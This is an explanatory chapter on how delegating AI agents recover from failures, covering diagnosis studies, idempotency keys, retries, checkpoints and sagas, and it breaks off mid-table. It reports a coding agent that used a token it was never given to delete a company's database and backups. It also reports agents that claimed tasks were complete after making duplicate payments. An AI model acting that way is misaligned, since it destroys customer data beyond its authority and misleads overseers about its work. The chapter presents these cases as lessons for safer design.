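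When it is unknown whether an action can be reversed, the best first response is one that is safe either way, if there is one. Here, the orchestrator should immediately ask the bank to cancel the payment. If the payment is still in the queue, this solves the problem, and if the bank has released it, the bank will refuse and nothing gets worse. Assuming that the payment is irreversible and waiting for the treasury officer is riskier, because the payment may become irreversible during the wait. Ending the payment worker's run wouldn't stop the money either. After asking the bank to cancel, the orchestrator can hold any other payments to that account and escalate.

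### The PocketOS deletion

Even a trivial failure can lead to an irreversible response. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database (the live customer data) of PocketOS, a Texas company that makes software for rental businesses. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* relies mainly on a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, for its account.

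According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task when it met a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting the database, using an API token (a kind of password for software) that it had found elsewhere in the system. The deletion required no confirmation, and the token had unlimited permissions. The deletion took nine seconds, and rental businesses lost access to recent reservations and customer records.

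In the decision table, a credential problem belongs under missing authority. The agent should have stopped and asked someone at PocketOS for the right credentials, which would have caused only a short delay. Using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose was a mistake even before the deletion.

The reversibility rule would not have prevented this if the agent had applied it only to the failed step. A failed login is completely reversible, so the rule would have allowed an automatic response. A delegator therefore also needs to apply the rule to each proposed response, and a deletion during recovery should need the same approval as any other deletion.

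Crane argued that instructions in a model's prompt are only advice, and that real limits have to be built into the services an agent uses. The incident supports this, since a read-only token would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided.

Other details are less certain. The newspaper carries no reply from Cursor's maker or the company that hosted the database. The agent reportedly erased all the backups too, yet PocketOS later restored a partial one with significant gaps in the data. In a written confession, the agent admitted that it had "guessed instead of verifying", but this is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can later write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what happened during the run.

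### How often the diagnosis is right

Every row of the decision table except the last requires the delegator to know what kind of failure it faces. Research on failure attribution (finding the agent and step responsible for a failed run) suggests that AI models often can't determine the kind of failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Wang and colleagues later drew 88 of the runs they examined from this dataset. Three human experts spent 84 hours marking the decisive error in each log, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled these by discussion.

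Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps. It found the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, in 53.5 percent of cases. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but still in only 14.2 percent of cases. Random guessing would have found the right step in about 12 percent.

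No method achieved both of the better figures. The model found the step only about 9 percent of the time when it read the whole log, and it found the agent about 32 percent of the time when it went through the log step by step.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same collection:

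| | GPT-4o (2025 study) | Five newer models (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, short logs | 51–54% | 57–67% |
| Right agent, long logs | 53–55% | 57–82% |
| Right step, short logs | 15–26% | 43–52% |
| Right step, long logs | 7–9% | 25–39% |

The GPT-4o ranges cover tests with and without the correct answer to the task, and use the better method for each measure. The percentages for the newer models are consistent with a test set of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log would change the result by almost four points. But the improvement in finding the decisive step is too large to be due to chance. The best of these models still missed it in about half of the short logs and three-fifths of the long ones.

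A more elaborate method helps a little. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to trace how wrong information passed from agent to agent, pick up to four suspect steps, and judge for each one whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. This method found the decisive step more often than the best earlier one, by 4.4 percentage points on short logs and 3.5 on long ones.

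Small models may also encode information about the decisive step that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 7B, as it read the logs. The classifier found the decisive step in 48 percent of short logs, while the model found it in at most 14 percent when asked.

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels. The collection includes the 25 runs in which the harness made up an answer after a content filter had stopped the orchestrator. Wang and colleagues found that in 21 of these, human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, so a diagnosis that correctly named the crash would have been scored as wrong.

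In other ways these tests are easier than real recovery. The model is given a complete log and told that the run failed, while a delegator in the middle of a run has only part of the log and isn't sure that anything is wrong.

A delegator doesn't always need to know exactly which step failed, and it can run tests to narrow down the cause. For example, if 12 bank-details results are missing, the orchestrator can look up a supplier that it knows is in the register. If the lookup returns the correct details, the cause is probably the worker or its request. If it doesn't, reassigning the subtask would be pointless, because the new worker would use the same register.

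Diagnosis also seems to work better when the failure comes with a clear signal, as it often does in programming. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined ten pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task in two different harnesses. Agents responded to 69 percent of failure signals with a diagnosis or a targeted fix, and this resolved the signal in 116 of 133 cases. Resolving a signal doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In failing runs, agents tended to dismiss or skip the decisive warning when it came from their own test.

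### New plans that keep the old mistake

A delegator may notice a failure and respond to it without removing the cause. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but only four of the responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for example, detected loops and made new plans, but the plans relied on the same false belief, and the agents were soon looping again.

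A new plan can make a failure worse because the agent bases it on the same notes as the old one. Suppose the reading worker records the wrong account number for Harlow Limited, and the bank rejects the payment because the name and number don't match. The orchestrator decides that the payment service is faulty and switches to another that doesn't compare names. The second payment goes through to the wrong account, because the new plan removed the only check that was working.

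A better response starts by checking the assumptions behind the failed step. The rejection is evidence that the account number is wrong, so before making a new plan, the orchestrator should mark the number as unverified, compare it with the supplier register, and find everything else that used it.

Wang and colleagues judged that rechecking beliefs against the outside world before acting could have caught the error in 41 of the 95 runs. Recording the source of each stored fact, and rejecting facts without one, would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control. It would mostly have stopped invented facts, such as the result of a lookup that never happened. Like their estimate for task contracts, these figures are judgements from recorded runs.

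### A test of targeted responses

Babu and Agrawal tested whether matching the response to the failure works better than always using the same one. They wrote 100 tasks that used simulated tools, such as an order lookup and a shipping estimator, and injected seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, incomplete replies and stale data. Their orchestrator classified each failure, chose a response from its table and checked the result.

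It completed 98.8 percent of the tasks. An orchestrator that only retried completed 94.5 percent, one that discarded its work and replanned completed 93.8 percent, and one with no recovery completed 70.1 percent. In a separate comparison, the advantage was largest when the orchestrators had only one attempt at recovery:

| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
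| Targeted response | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Full replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Targeting seems worthwhile when time is short. With five attempts, though, the choice of response hardly mattered, partly because the simulation generated new faults on every attempt, so even stale data could disappear after a plain retry. A real supplier register that is out of date will usually still be out of date a minute later, so retrying would probably do worse outside the simulation.

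Diagnosis was unrealistically easy in Babu and Agrawal's tests, because every fault belonged to one of seven known types and usually came with an explicit error signal. When they removed the part that classified failures, success in the tests with faults fell from 99.3 to 95.7 percent, so most of the benefit depended on recognising the failure. An orchestrator that could identify the cause only half the time would presumably gain much less.

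These experiments also used a fixed program in place of the language model. In a small test with a live model but still with simulated tools and faults, all three recovery methods completed all of their 30 runs. This shows that the targeted method can run with a real model, but not that it is better than retrying.

### Responses that spoil a good run

Many alarms are false, so a delegator also has to consider how its response will affect work that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured this by running an agent on simulated household tasks and copying each run at a chosen point. One copy continued as before. In the other, the harness did a refresh, which means it observed the surroundings again and gave the agent the result. They counted a run as rescued by the refresh if only the refreshed copy succeeded, and as spoiled by it if only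 the other copy did.

In some runs, Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's latest observation with an outdated one. Across 106 tasks, an immediate refresh rescued 17 of these runs and spoiled 10. When the observation was already correct, the refresh rescued 2 runs and spoiled 6. The first result averages to a gain of about 7 percentage points, which obscures the 10 spoiled runs. Both average effects were small enough to be due to chance.

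Replanning without new information did worse than refreshing the agent's observation. In a separate set of 67 tasks, asking the agent to reconsider its next actions lowered success by 15 points when its observation was correct. When the observation was outdated, replanning raised success by only 1.5 points, while refreshing the observation raised it by 13. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that new plans tend to keep the old mistake.

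A refresh also helped when the harness hid the new observation from the agent. Of the ten runs in this set that a full refresh rescued, eight also succeeded with the observation hidden. So the new information can't explain most of the benefit, and it isn't clear what does.

Xiao and colleagues then built a program that decides when to refresh. It estimates p₀, the chance of success if the run continues undisturbed, and p₁, the chance of success after a refresh. It then calculates

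(1 − p₀)p₁ − λp₀(1 − p₁).

The first part is large when the run is likely to fail if left alone and succeed with a refresh. The second is large when a refresh is likely to make a run fail that would otherwise succeed, and λ sets the weight of that risk. If λ = 1, the expression equals p₁ − p₀, the gain in the chance of success. Xiao and colleagues used λ = 2 and required a score of at least zero. A run with a 60 percent chance of success if left alone qualified only if a refresh would raise that to at least 75 percent. The program also had to be fairly confident that the observation was wrong.

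On 75 new tasks, each under four conditions, the program raised success from 70.3 to 73.3 percent, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2. It never interfered when the observation was correct. A simpler program that refreshed whenever an observation looked suspicious, about as often as the first, reached 72.3 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-14B, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger agents.

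*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) argues from a simplified setting that once an agent can finish the remaining work on its own, further control by the harness makes the run less reliable and brings no benefit. In the invoice run, a false alarm about a correct account number should therefore lead to one more lookup in the register, which leaves the existing work unchanged, before anyone considers a new plan.

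## Retrying without doing the same thing twice

Unlike retrying a lookup, retrying a payment may do harm. Suppose the payment worker asks the bank to pay Harlow Limited €4,000 for invoice 4471 and gets no reply within 30 seconds.

### What silence can mean

When the worker gets no reply from the bank, it can't tell what happened. The request may never have reached the bank. It may have arrived and failed, perhaps because the bank's software crashed before it moved any money. Or the bank may have paid Harlow and its reply was lost.

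The request may also still be waiting, for example in a queue at the bank, and go through ten minutes later. This case is especially awkward because the worker can check the company's account, correctly see no payment, and then cause a duplicate by trying again.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this kind of uncertainty. Li simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, made requests to them go wrong in various ways, and recorded every action that took effect. The study covered 25,930 runs across nine recent models. Some pairs of runs differed only in whether the unanswered request had gone through. Agents took the same first step after the timeout in 87 percent of these pairs, compared with 82 percent of pairs in which the situations were identical. So the agents couldn't tell whether the request had gone through, and a better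 model wouldn't have helped, because the timeout contained no information about it.

### At most once, at least once, effectively once

Under at-most-once execution, the worker sends the request only once. The company can't pay twice, but it may not pay at all. Under at-least-once execution, the worker keeps sending the request until the bank confirms. The company will pay Harlow as long as the bank eventually responds, but it may pay more than once.

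Making sure that an action happens at most once or at least once is fairly simple, but making sure that it happens exactly once is harder, according to *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS. The sender can't guarantee this alone if the network loses messages. Usually, the sender repeats the request until it gets an answer, and the receiver recognizes the repeats and ignores them. This is called effectively-once execution.

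These guarantees can cover less than they seem to. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes software that runs multi-step jobs and resumes them after an interruption. By default, the software reruns the interrupted step, so a step that charges a card could charge it twice. A developer can set the step to at-most-once, but the setting applies to each attempt, so the software will still rerun the step if it is configured to retry failed steps. To charge the card no more than once, the developer must also turn off retries for that step.

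### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is a label for one intended action. It lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request. For invoice 4471, the process would go like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key and saves it together with the complete payment request.
2. The harness sends the request and the key to the bank.
3. The bank's system looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the system records it, makes the payment, and saves the result under the key.
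4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the saved request again with the same key.
5. The bank's system finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again.

If the original request never arrived, the second one triggers the payment. If the original is only late, whichever request arrives first triggers the payment and the other has no effect. Li proves that resending with the same key until a reply arrives is safe in all these cases, provided the service never acts on a key more than once.

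Services often delete keys after a set period, commonly 24 hours, so a key from Friday's payment run may not prevent a duplicate on Monday. Some services, including the payment company Stripe, also reject a known key if the details of the request have changed, so the harness should resend the saved request unchanged. If a retry returns an error about a duplicate request, AWS recommends treating it as a success, since the error usually means that the first attempt worked.

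### Why the harness should issue the key

A key derived from the text of the request changes whenever the model rewords the retry, for example by writing "Harlow Ltd" instead of "Harlow Limited". Even systems designed for safe retries can have this weakness. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time. The key stays the same while the software handles a single call. But if the model makes the call again later, a new spelling or time period would change the key, as would giving the payment to another worker.

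It is better to derive the key from facts about the business event that stay the same however the request is worded. For Harlow's payment, the key could combine the invoice number with the payment run number. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) similarly proposes that each tool specify which input fields go into its key.

If the company pays invoice 4471 in two instalments, the key should include the instalment number. Otherwise both payments will have the same key, and the bank will ignore the second. The payment run must also keep the same number after a restart. If the orchestrator crashes and restarts under a new run number, all 200 invoices will get new keys, and the bank will treat every repeated payment as new.

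Models are also unreliable at handling keys. In one of Li's experiments, every service accepted keys and the agents decided how to use them. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68 percent of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate.

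Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, found that a misleading label can be enough to confuse a model. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that a request had timed out, gave it the correct key, and explained that repeating the request with this key was safe. They also showed it a second, useless key. When they labelled the useless key "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 trials. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 trials, used the useless key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in the other 19. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test was artificial, but there is little reason to give a model this choice when ordinary software can attach the right key. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue more generally that guarantees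 should come from a predictable component, because a model's plans and actions may be wrong.

### Checking before trying again

Many services don't accept keys. The alternative is reconciliation, which means finding out what happened in the outside system before acting again. The payment worker could search the bank's outgoing payments for invoice 4471 and check that the amount and account match.

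Mansoor and colleagues built this into a layer of software between the agent and its tools. After an unclear result, the software waits briefly and checks whether the action took effect. It reports success if the action worked and tries again if it didn't. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again without resending anything.

The experiments used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to set up a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the agent using ordinary retries duplicated an action in 72 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for the agent that checked before retrying. This probably exaggerates the benefit of checking, because the first agent was prompted to retry without checking. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never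 retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried, so most of the improvement seems to come from the check.

Checking can fail when a change takes time to appear. In Li's simulation, a sent email could take two minutes to show up in the Sent folder. If the email went out 90 seconds late, it might appear only after 210 seconds. An agent that waited two minutes after the timeout could still find nothing and send a second copy. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request caused a duplicate.

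Checking can't solve this completely. Suppose the orchestrator always resends a lost payment within 10 minutes, and the bank's list is up to 2 minutes out of date. If the original payment arrives more than 12 minutes late, every check during those 10 minutes gives the same result as if the payment had been lost, so the orchestrator pays again and Harlow gets the money twice. Li proves this for any policy that relies only on observation. The exception is a service with a known maximum delay, because the worker can wait for that time plus the lag in the list before it checks.

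Li also tested how well waiting works, first with requests that always arrived 90 seconds late, then with delays anywhere from 40 seconds to 2 hours:

| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Success, varying delay | Average run time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
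| Keys on every write | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Success here means the agent completed the task without doing anything twice. Waiting works well if the delay is short and predictable. Otherwise keys are faster and safer, although the exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose.

Agents duplicated about 30 percent of non-repeatable actions when they could check whether the action had already gone through, but only 13 percent when they couldn't. They trusted the check even if it was out of date, whereas without one they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer.

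Liu and colleagues give a precise rule for when a retry is justified. Either the service guarantees that repeating the request with this key will have no further effect, or the delegator has proof that the original attempt is over and did nothing. An empty list of payments is not proof, because it fits three different situations:

| Response | Original payment failed | Original is still on its way | Original went through, list is out of date |
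|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
| Retry with a new key | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Don't retry | Not paid | Paid once | Paid once |

Under this rule, a retry with a new key is a mistake even when it happens to work. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the orchestrator could ask the bank to cancel the original payment. Once the bank confirms the cancellation, the orchestrator can safely send a new request.

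### How long to wait between attempts

If the supplier register is overloaded, immediate retries will only add to its load. The standard approach is exponential backoff, in which the limit on each wait is twice the last one. Workers also need some randomness, known as jitter. Without it, workers that lost contact at the same moment would all come back together after one second, then again after two more. A common formula, which Vercel, a web hosting company, lists as "full jitter", is

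wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^n)),

where n is 0 before the first retry, 1 before the second, and so on. The worker picks a random time between zero and the limit, and the cap keeps the limit from growing forever. With a base of 1 second and a cap above 32 seconds, the upper limits of six waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, or 63 seconds in all. Because each wait is on average half its limit, the expected total is about 32 seconds.

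Retrying without random delays can slow recovery. Vercel describes a June 2025 Google Cloud outage in which restarting programs all contacted the same database at once. Recovery took about 2 hours and 40 minutes in the worst-affected region, compared with about 40 minutes elsewhere.

A worker also needs a limit on attempts, especially because retries multiply when several layers of software each retry separately. The limit should take the deadline into account. If the payment service stops responding at 16:59, six retries could continue past the 17:00 deadline, so the orchestrator should decide before 17:00 what to do about the unpaid invoices.

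Backoff reduces the load that retries put on a service, but it doesn't prevent duplicate actions. A worker that waits 32 seconds and then resends a payment without its original idempotency key can still pay twice.

### Errors that a retry can't fix

A worker should never resend a request unchanged if the service rejected it as malformed, refused permission, or turned it down for a lasting reason such as a closed account.

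When a service returns a "too many requests" error, the worker should wait for as long as the response specifies. Sample code from AWS retries after this error and a few others on a list, and stops after any other error. That is a sensible default because it prevents repeated attempts after an error nobody anticipated. But the list includes gateway timeouts, which mean that an intermediate server didn't get an answer in time. A payment may or may not have gone through in that case, just as when no response arrives, so the worker should retry it only with the original key or after establishing that the first attempt is over.

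A general server error is as ambiguous as a timeout, because the service may have completed the action before the error occurred. Agents seem to find this harder to recognize. In Li's tests, the six strongest models repeated a completed action in 0.5 percent of runs after a timeout and 8 percent after a server error. For two weaker models, the figures were 18 and 47 percent. Presumably the word "error" makes a failure seem more certain than it is.

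### How often agents repeat an action

The same six models did much worse when they couldn't find out what had happened by checking. They caused a duplicate in 56 percent of runs where the request was still on its way, and in 74 percent of runs where the network delivered the request twice.

The second figure depends little on the models' judgement, and eight of the nine models had a rate of 74 or 75 percent. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets a normal confirmation, so it has no reason to suspect a problem. Only a key on the original request can prevent the duplicate, and most of the simulated services didn't accept one.

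Li then changed the services so that every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. Agents used the keys in 98 percent of runs with a fault, although nobody had told them to. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent.

The starting figure of 28 percent is much lower than 56 or 74 percent because it appears to average over four models and all the faults in that experiment, including many that a careful agent could resolve by checking. The figures of 56 and 74 percent cover only the two hardest faults. Keys help most where checking fails, and for those two faults they reduced duplicates from 61 to 9 percent and from 74 to 7 percent across the same four models.

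These results come from simulated services, and Li added the experiment with keys after seeing earlier results. The real rates may also be higher, since every task ended with a reminder to do each action exactly once. Without the reminder, the duplication rate for delayed requests rose from 58 to 71 percent. A delegator also can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, since the agent reported the task complete in 90 percent of the runs that had one.

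Automatic retries by the harness can be worse than letting the agent decide whether to retry. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that resent a request up to three times after any error. The tests ran two small Llama models on 12 simulated business tasks and dropped the reply after an action had succeeded. The harness caused duplicates in 53 percent of trials. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did no better, with duplicates in 66 percent. Li found that silently retrying failed requests in software lowered the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. The duplicate had often happened before the agent knew of any problem.

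Keys helped Sah and colleagues' agents only where the service recognized them. Only three of the 12 tasks had such a service, and adding keys reduced duplicates from 53 to 45 percent. In a test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Sah and colleagues made every service recognize keys, and there were no duplicates. Among trials where the agent could do the task when no fault occurred, it recovered in 97 percent, up from 33 percent.

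Other safeguards at the service can also prevent duplicates. One of the 12 tasks changed the structure of a database, and retries never caused a duplicate because the database rejected repeats of the same change. In the invoice run, the ledger could likewise reject a second entry for the same payment.

Sah and colleagues interrupted four tasks partway through a change, and neither plain retries nor a separate key for each request recovered any of them. Checking the current state before retrying recovered one, a cloud deployment where the agent could see which part was already in place and complete the rest. In another task, the interrupted change left a lock on a code repository, and every later attempt failed because the lock was still there.

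## Undoing partial work

Suppose the payment run crashes at 16:00, after the company has paid 120 of the 200 invoices, and someone then finds that a few of those payments were wrong. How much the company can undo depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Examples | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Account numbers read from invoices, the list of finished checks, the orchestrator's plan | Go back to a saved copy |
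| Compensable | Ledger entries, payments to suppliers willing to return them | Take a new action that offsets the old one |
| Neither | Emails that suppliers have read, money that a fraudster has withdrawn | Limit the damage and report it |

The same type of action can belong in different rows. A long-standing supplier will probably return €4,000 it isn't owed, but a fraudster won't.

### Saving the agent and its surroundings together

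A useful checkpoint saves an agent's context and its environment at the same moment. The context is everything the model receives as input, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files and databases.

Suppose a worker adds 20 suppliers to a spreadsheet, makes a mistake, and goes back to a checkpoint from before it added them. If the harness restores only the context, the worker has no record of the 20 suppliers and adds them again. If the harness restores only the spreadsheet, the worker's notes still list the suppliers as added, so it never adds them.

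Mraz and colleagues point out that the harness can't recreate a lost context by running the model again, because the model would probably write something different. Restoring the environment is also difficult because, although many file systems, databases and code repositories can return to an earlier version, they have no shared way of returning to the same point in an agent's task.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves and restores the two together. It works like this:

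1. At each decision by the model, the software saves the agent's context and the state of its workspace, the folder of files it is working on.
2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it looks through a list of its checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each one, and picks one to return to.
3. The agent writes a note about what it has learned, such as an approach that failed.
4. The software restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

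Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with between 5 and 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program told it about the first requirement it hadn't met. The run ended in failure if the agent fell short on the same requirement five times in a row. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed far more tasks when they could rewind, but only if the system restored everything and kept the note:

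| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Both restored, no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent lost track of changes that were still in the files. Rewinding without a note was also worse, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

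In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images, then catalog a set of files, six of them deliberately damaged, without altering any. The agent ran the cataloging program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that couldn't rewind made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning after every failure. This restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs to the library, and none of its 26 attempts met all the requirements. The agent that could rewind went back to just before it ran the cataloging program, which kept its repairs and brought back the original damaged files.

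Rewinding also rescued some runs that had already failed. Zhuang and colleagues made two identical copies of each of 50 failed runs and told the agents in both to try a different approach. Agents that could rewind completed 15 of the tasks, compared with 4 for those that couldn't.

The benefit may be smaller on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of programming tasks, rewinding raised success only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. Zhuang and colleagues' own tasks suit the method because many involve operations that an ordinary tool can't undo, and a reliable program alerts the agent whenever something is wrong. An agent that pays invoices, for example, rarely gets such clear feedback.

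The system also restores only the files in the workspace. In the payment run, it could recover the spreadsheet of checked suppliers but not the money from the 120 payments. A restored agent can repeat actions it has already committed unless the system keeps a separate record of every effect already released.

### When the plan itself is wrong

Restoring a checkpoint can lead to the same failure again, because the checkpoint also preserves the plan. Wang and colleagues assessed whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the first mistake would have been enough in the 95 failed runs they studied. It would have been in 35. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach.

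If the finance manager's instructions say to pay every invoice in the folder, an orchestrator restored to any earlier point will still pay duplicate invoices until somebody corrects the instructions.

Zhuang and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, because their agents did more than restore a saved state. They could return to a point before a bad plan, and they had a note on why it had failed and feedback on what was still missing. Wang and colleagues' figure, like their other estimates, is a judgement from recorded runs. Both studies suggest that a restored agent will probably fail in the same way unless it gets new information.

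A checkpoint also doesn't detect errors. Wang and colleagues' annotator listed the safeguards that would have both revealed the error and reached the affected state, and included checkpoints in only one run.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

A backup is unreliable if the agent can delete it, because the mistake that makes a restore necessary may also destroy the backup. This reportedly happened when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database.

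The company should store checkpoints and records of released payments under a separate login that no worker has. Workers can send new records there but can't change or delete old ones. It should also restore a copy from time to time to make sure the copy works.

### Sagas

The standard method for undoing payments, bookings and other outside actions comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which addressed a problem with long database transactions. Databases normally treat a group of related changes as a transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. A long transaction holds database resources while it runs, which delays many shorter ones.

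Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes. Each also has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn, which offsets its effects. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions offset the ones that did.

If T4 fails, the system can recover in two ways. In backward recovery, it compensates for the finished steps in reverse order, so the sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. In forward recovery, it returns to a save point, tries T4 again, and continues to the end. A system can combine the two, for example by trying T4 three times before undoing the finished steps.

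Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the orchestrator moves €4,000 from the company's savings account to its payment account, then pays Harlow Limited. To undo this, it should get the money back from Harlow and then return it to savings. If it tries to refill savings first, the payment account may be empty. The order makes no difference when steps don't depend on each other, such as payments to different suppliers.

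A drawback of sagas is that other people can see and use the results before the saga has finished. A manager who looks at the ledger at 15:30 may postpone a purchase because the company seems short of cash. If the orchestrator later reverses the entry, the manager will still have postponed the purchase.

### The payment run as a saga

Each of the three steps with side effects needs a compensation:

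| Step | Compensation | How the compensation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| T1: pay the supplier | C1: get a refund | The supplier refuses or has gone bankrupt |
| T2: post the payment to the ledger | C2: post an entry showing that the supplier owes the money back | Someone has already made a decision based on the first entry |
| T3: email the supplier | C3: email a correction | The supplier has already acted on the first email |

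After the crash at 16:00, the company should use forward recovery for most of the run. It owed the money to nearly all of the 120 suppliers it had paid, so asking them to return it would make no sense. The orchestrator should add any missing ledger entries for those payments, send any missing emails, and then pay the other 80 invoices.

Backward recovery is better for payments that were mistakes. Suppose Harlow sent invoice 4471 twice and the company paid both copies. The orchestrator emails Harlow that the second €4,000 payment was an error (C3), records in the ledger that Harlow owes it (C2), and asks for a refund (C1). If Harlow agrees, the company gets its money back, but not everything is as it was before. The ledger contains extra entries, the money was missing for a few days, and the bank may have charged a fee.

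Harlow may also refuse, perhaps because it claims the company owes it for an older invoice. Asking again is unlikely to help. The treasury officer might deduct the €4,000 from Harlow's next invoice, but that only works if Harlow sends another one, and it could start a dispute. Otherwise the company has to take legal action or accept the loss. The saga's guarantee depends on every compensation eventually succeeding. A database can ensure this for its own records, but it can't control a supplier's decisions.

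The orchestrator should therefore record each compensation as done, failed or still waiting. It shouldn't report a refund as complete when it has only requested one. A compensation also has side effects, so it needs the same protection from duplicates as a payment. If the orchestrator crashes during C2 and runs it again, it could record that Harlow owes €8,000.

### What happened when agents used sagas

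Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied the idea to teams of AI agents. For each operation, their software saves the inputs, the result, the agent's reasoning and the action that would compensate for it. It also keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations, which it uses to work out what to undo after a failure.

The main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. If a later booking fails, the system cancels the earlier bookings that depend on it, pays any cancellation fees, and replans only the affected part of the trip. The system can cancel a booking without the agent that made it, because the saved record contains the necessary details.

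Chang and Geng tested their system, SagaLLM, on four planning problems. In one, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when the father learns that his plane will land three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that broke four of the original rules and left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. SagaLLM returned each person to their last saved position, combined the old rules with the new arrival time, and had separate agents check the travel and the cooking.

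This tests whether agents remember rules when plans change. It provides little evidence about compensation, which in the dinner problem meant only canceling schedule entries, where a cancellation can't be refused. SagaLLM also may not have been necessary, since OpenAI's o1 model followed all the rules without it.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the recovery to ordinary software. RAC records every tool call in a log. If a call fails, the software tries it again, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse, compensates for each completed action, and reports what it has done to the agent. A developer can specify the compensations in advance, for example by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight". Otherwise, a language model tries to identify them.

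Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and two ordinary agents, one of which had instructions and examples on how to recover. The five planning problems they took from an existing benchmark revealed little about recovery, because even the plain agent solved all of them every time. They therefore wrote three harder problems with failures that the task descriptions didn't mention. Each method had three attempts at each problem using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

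| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
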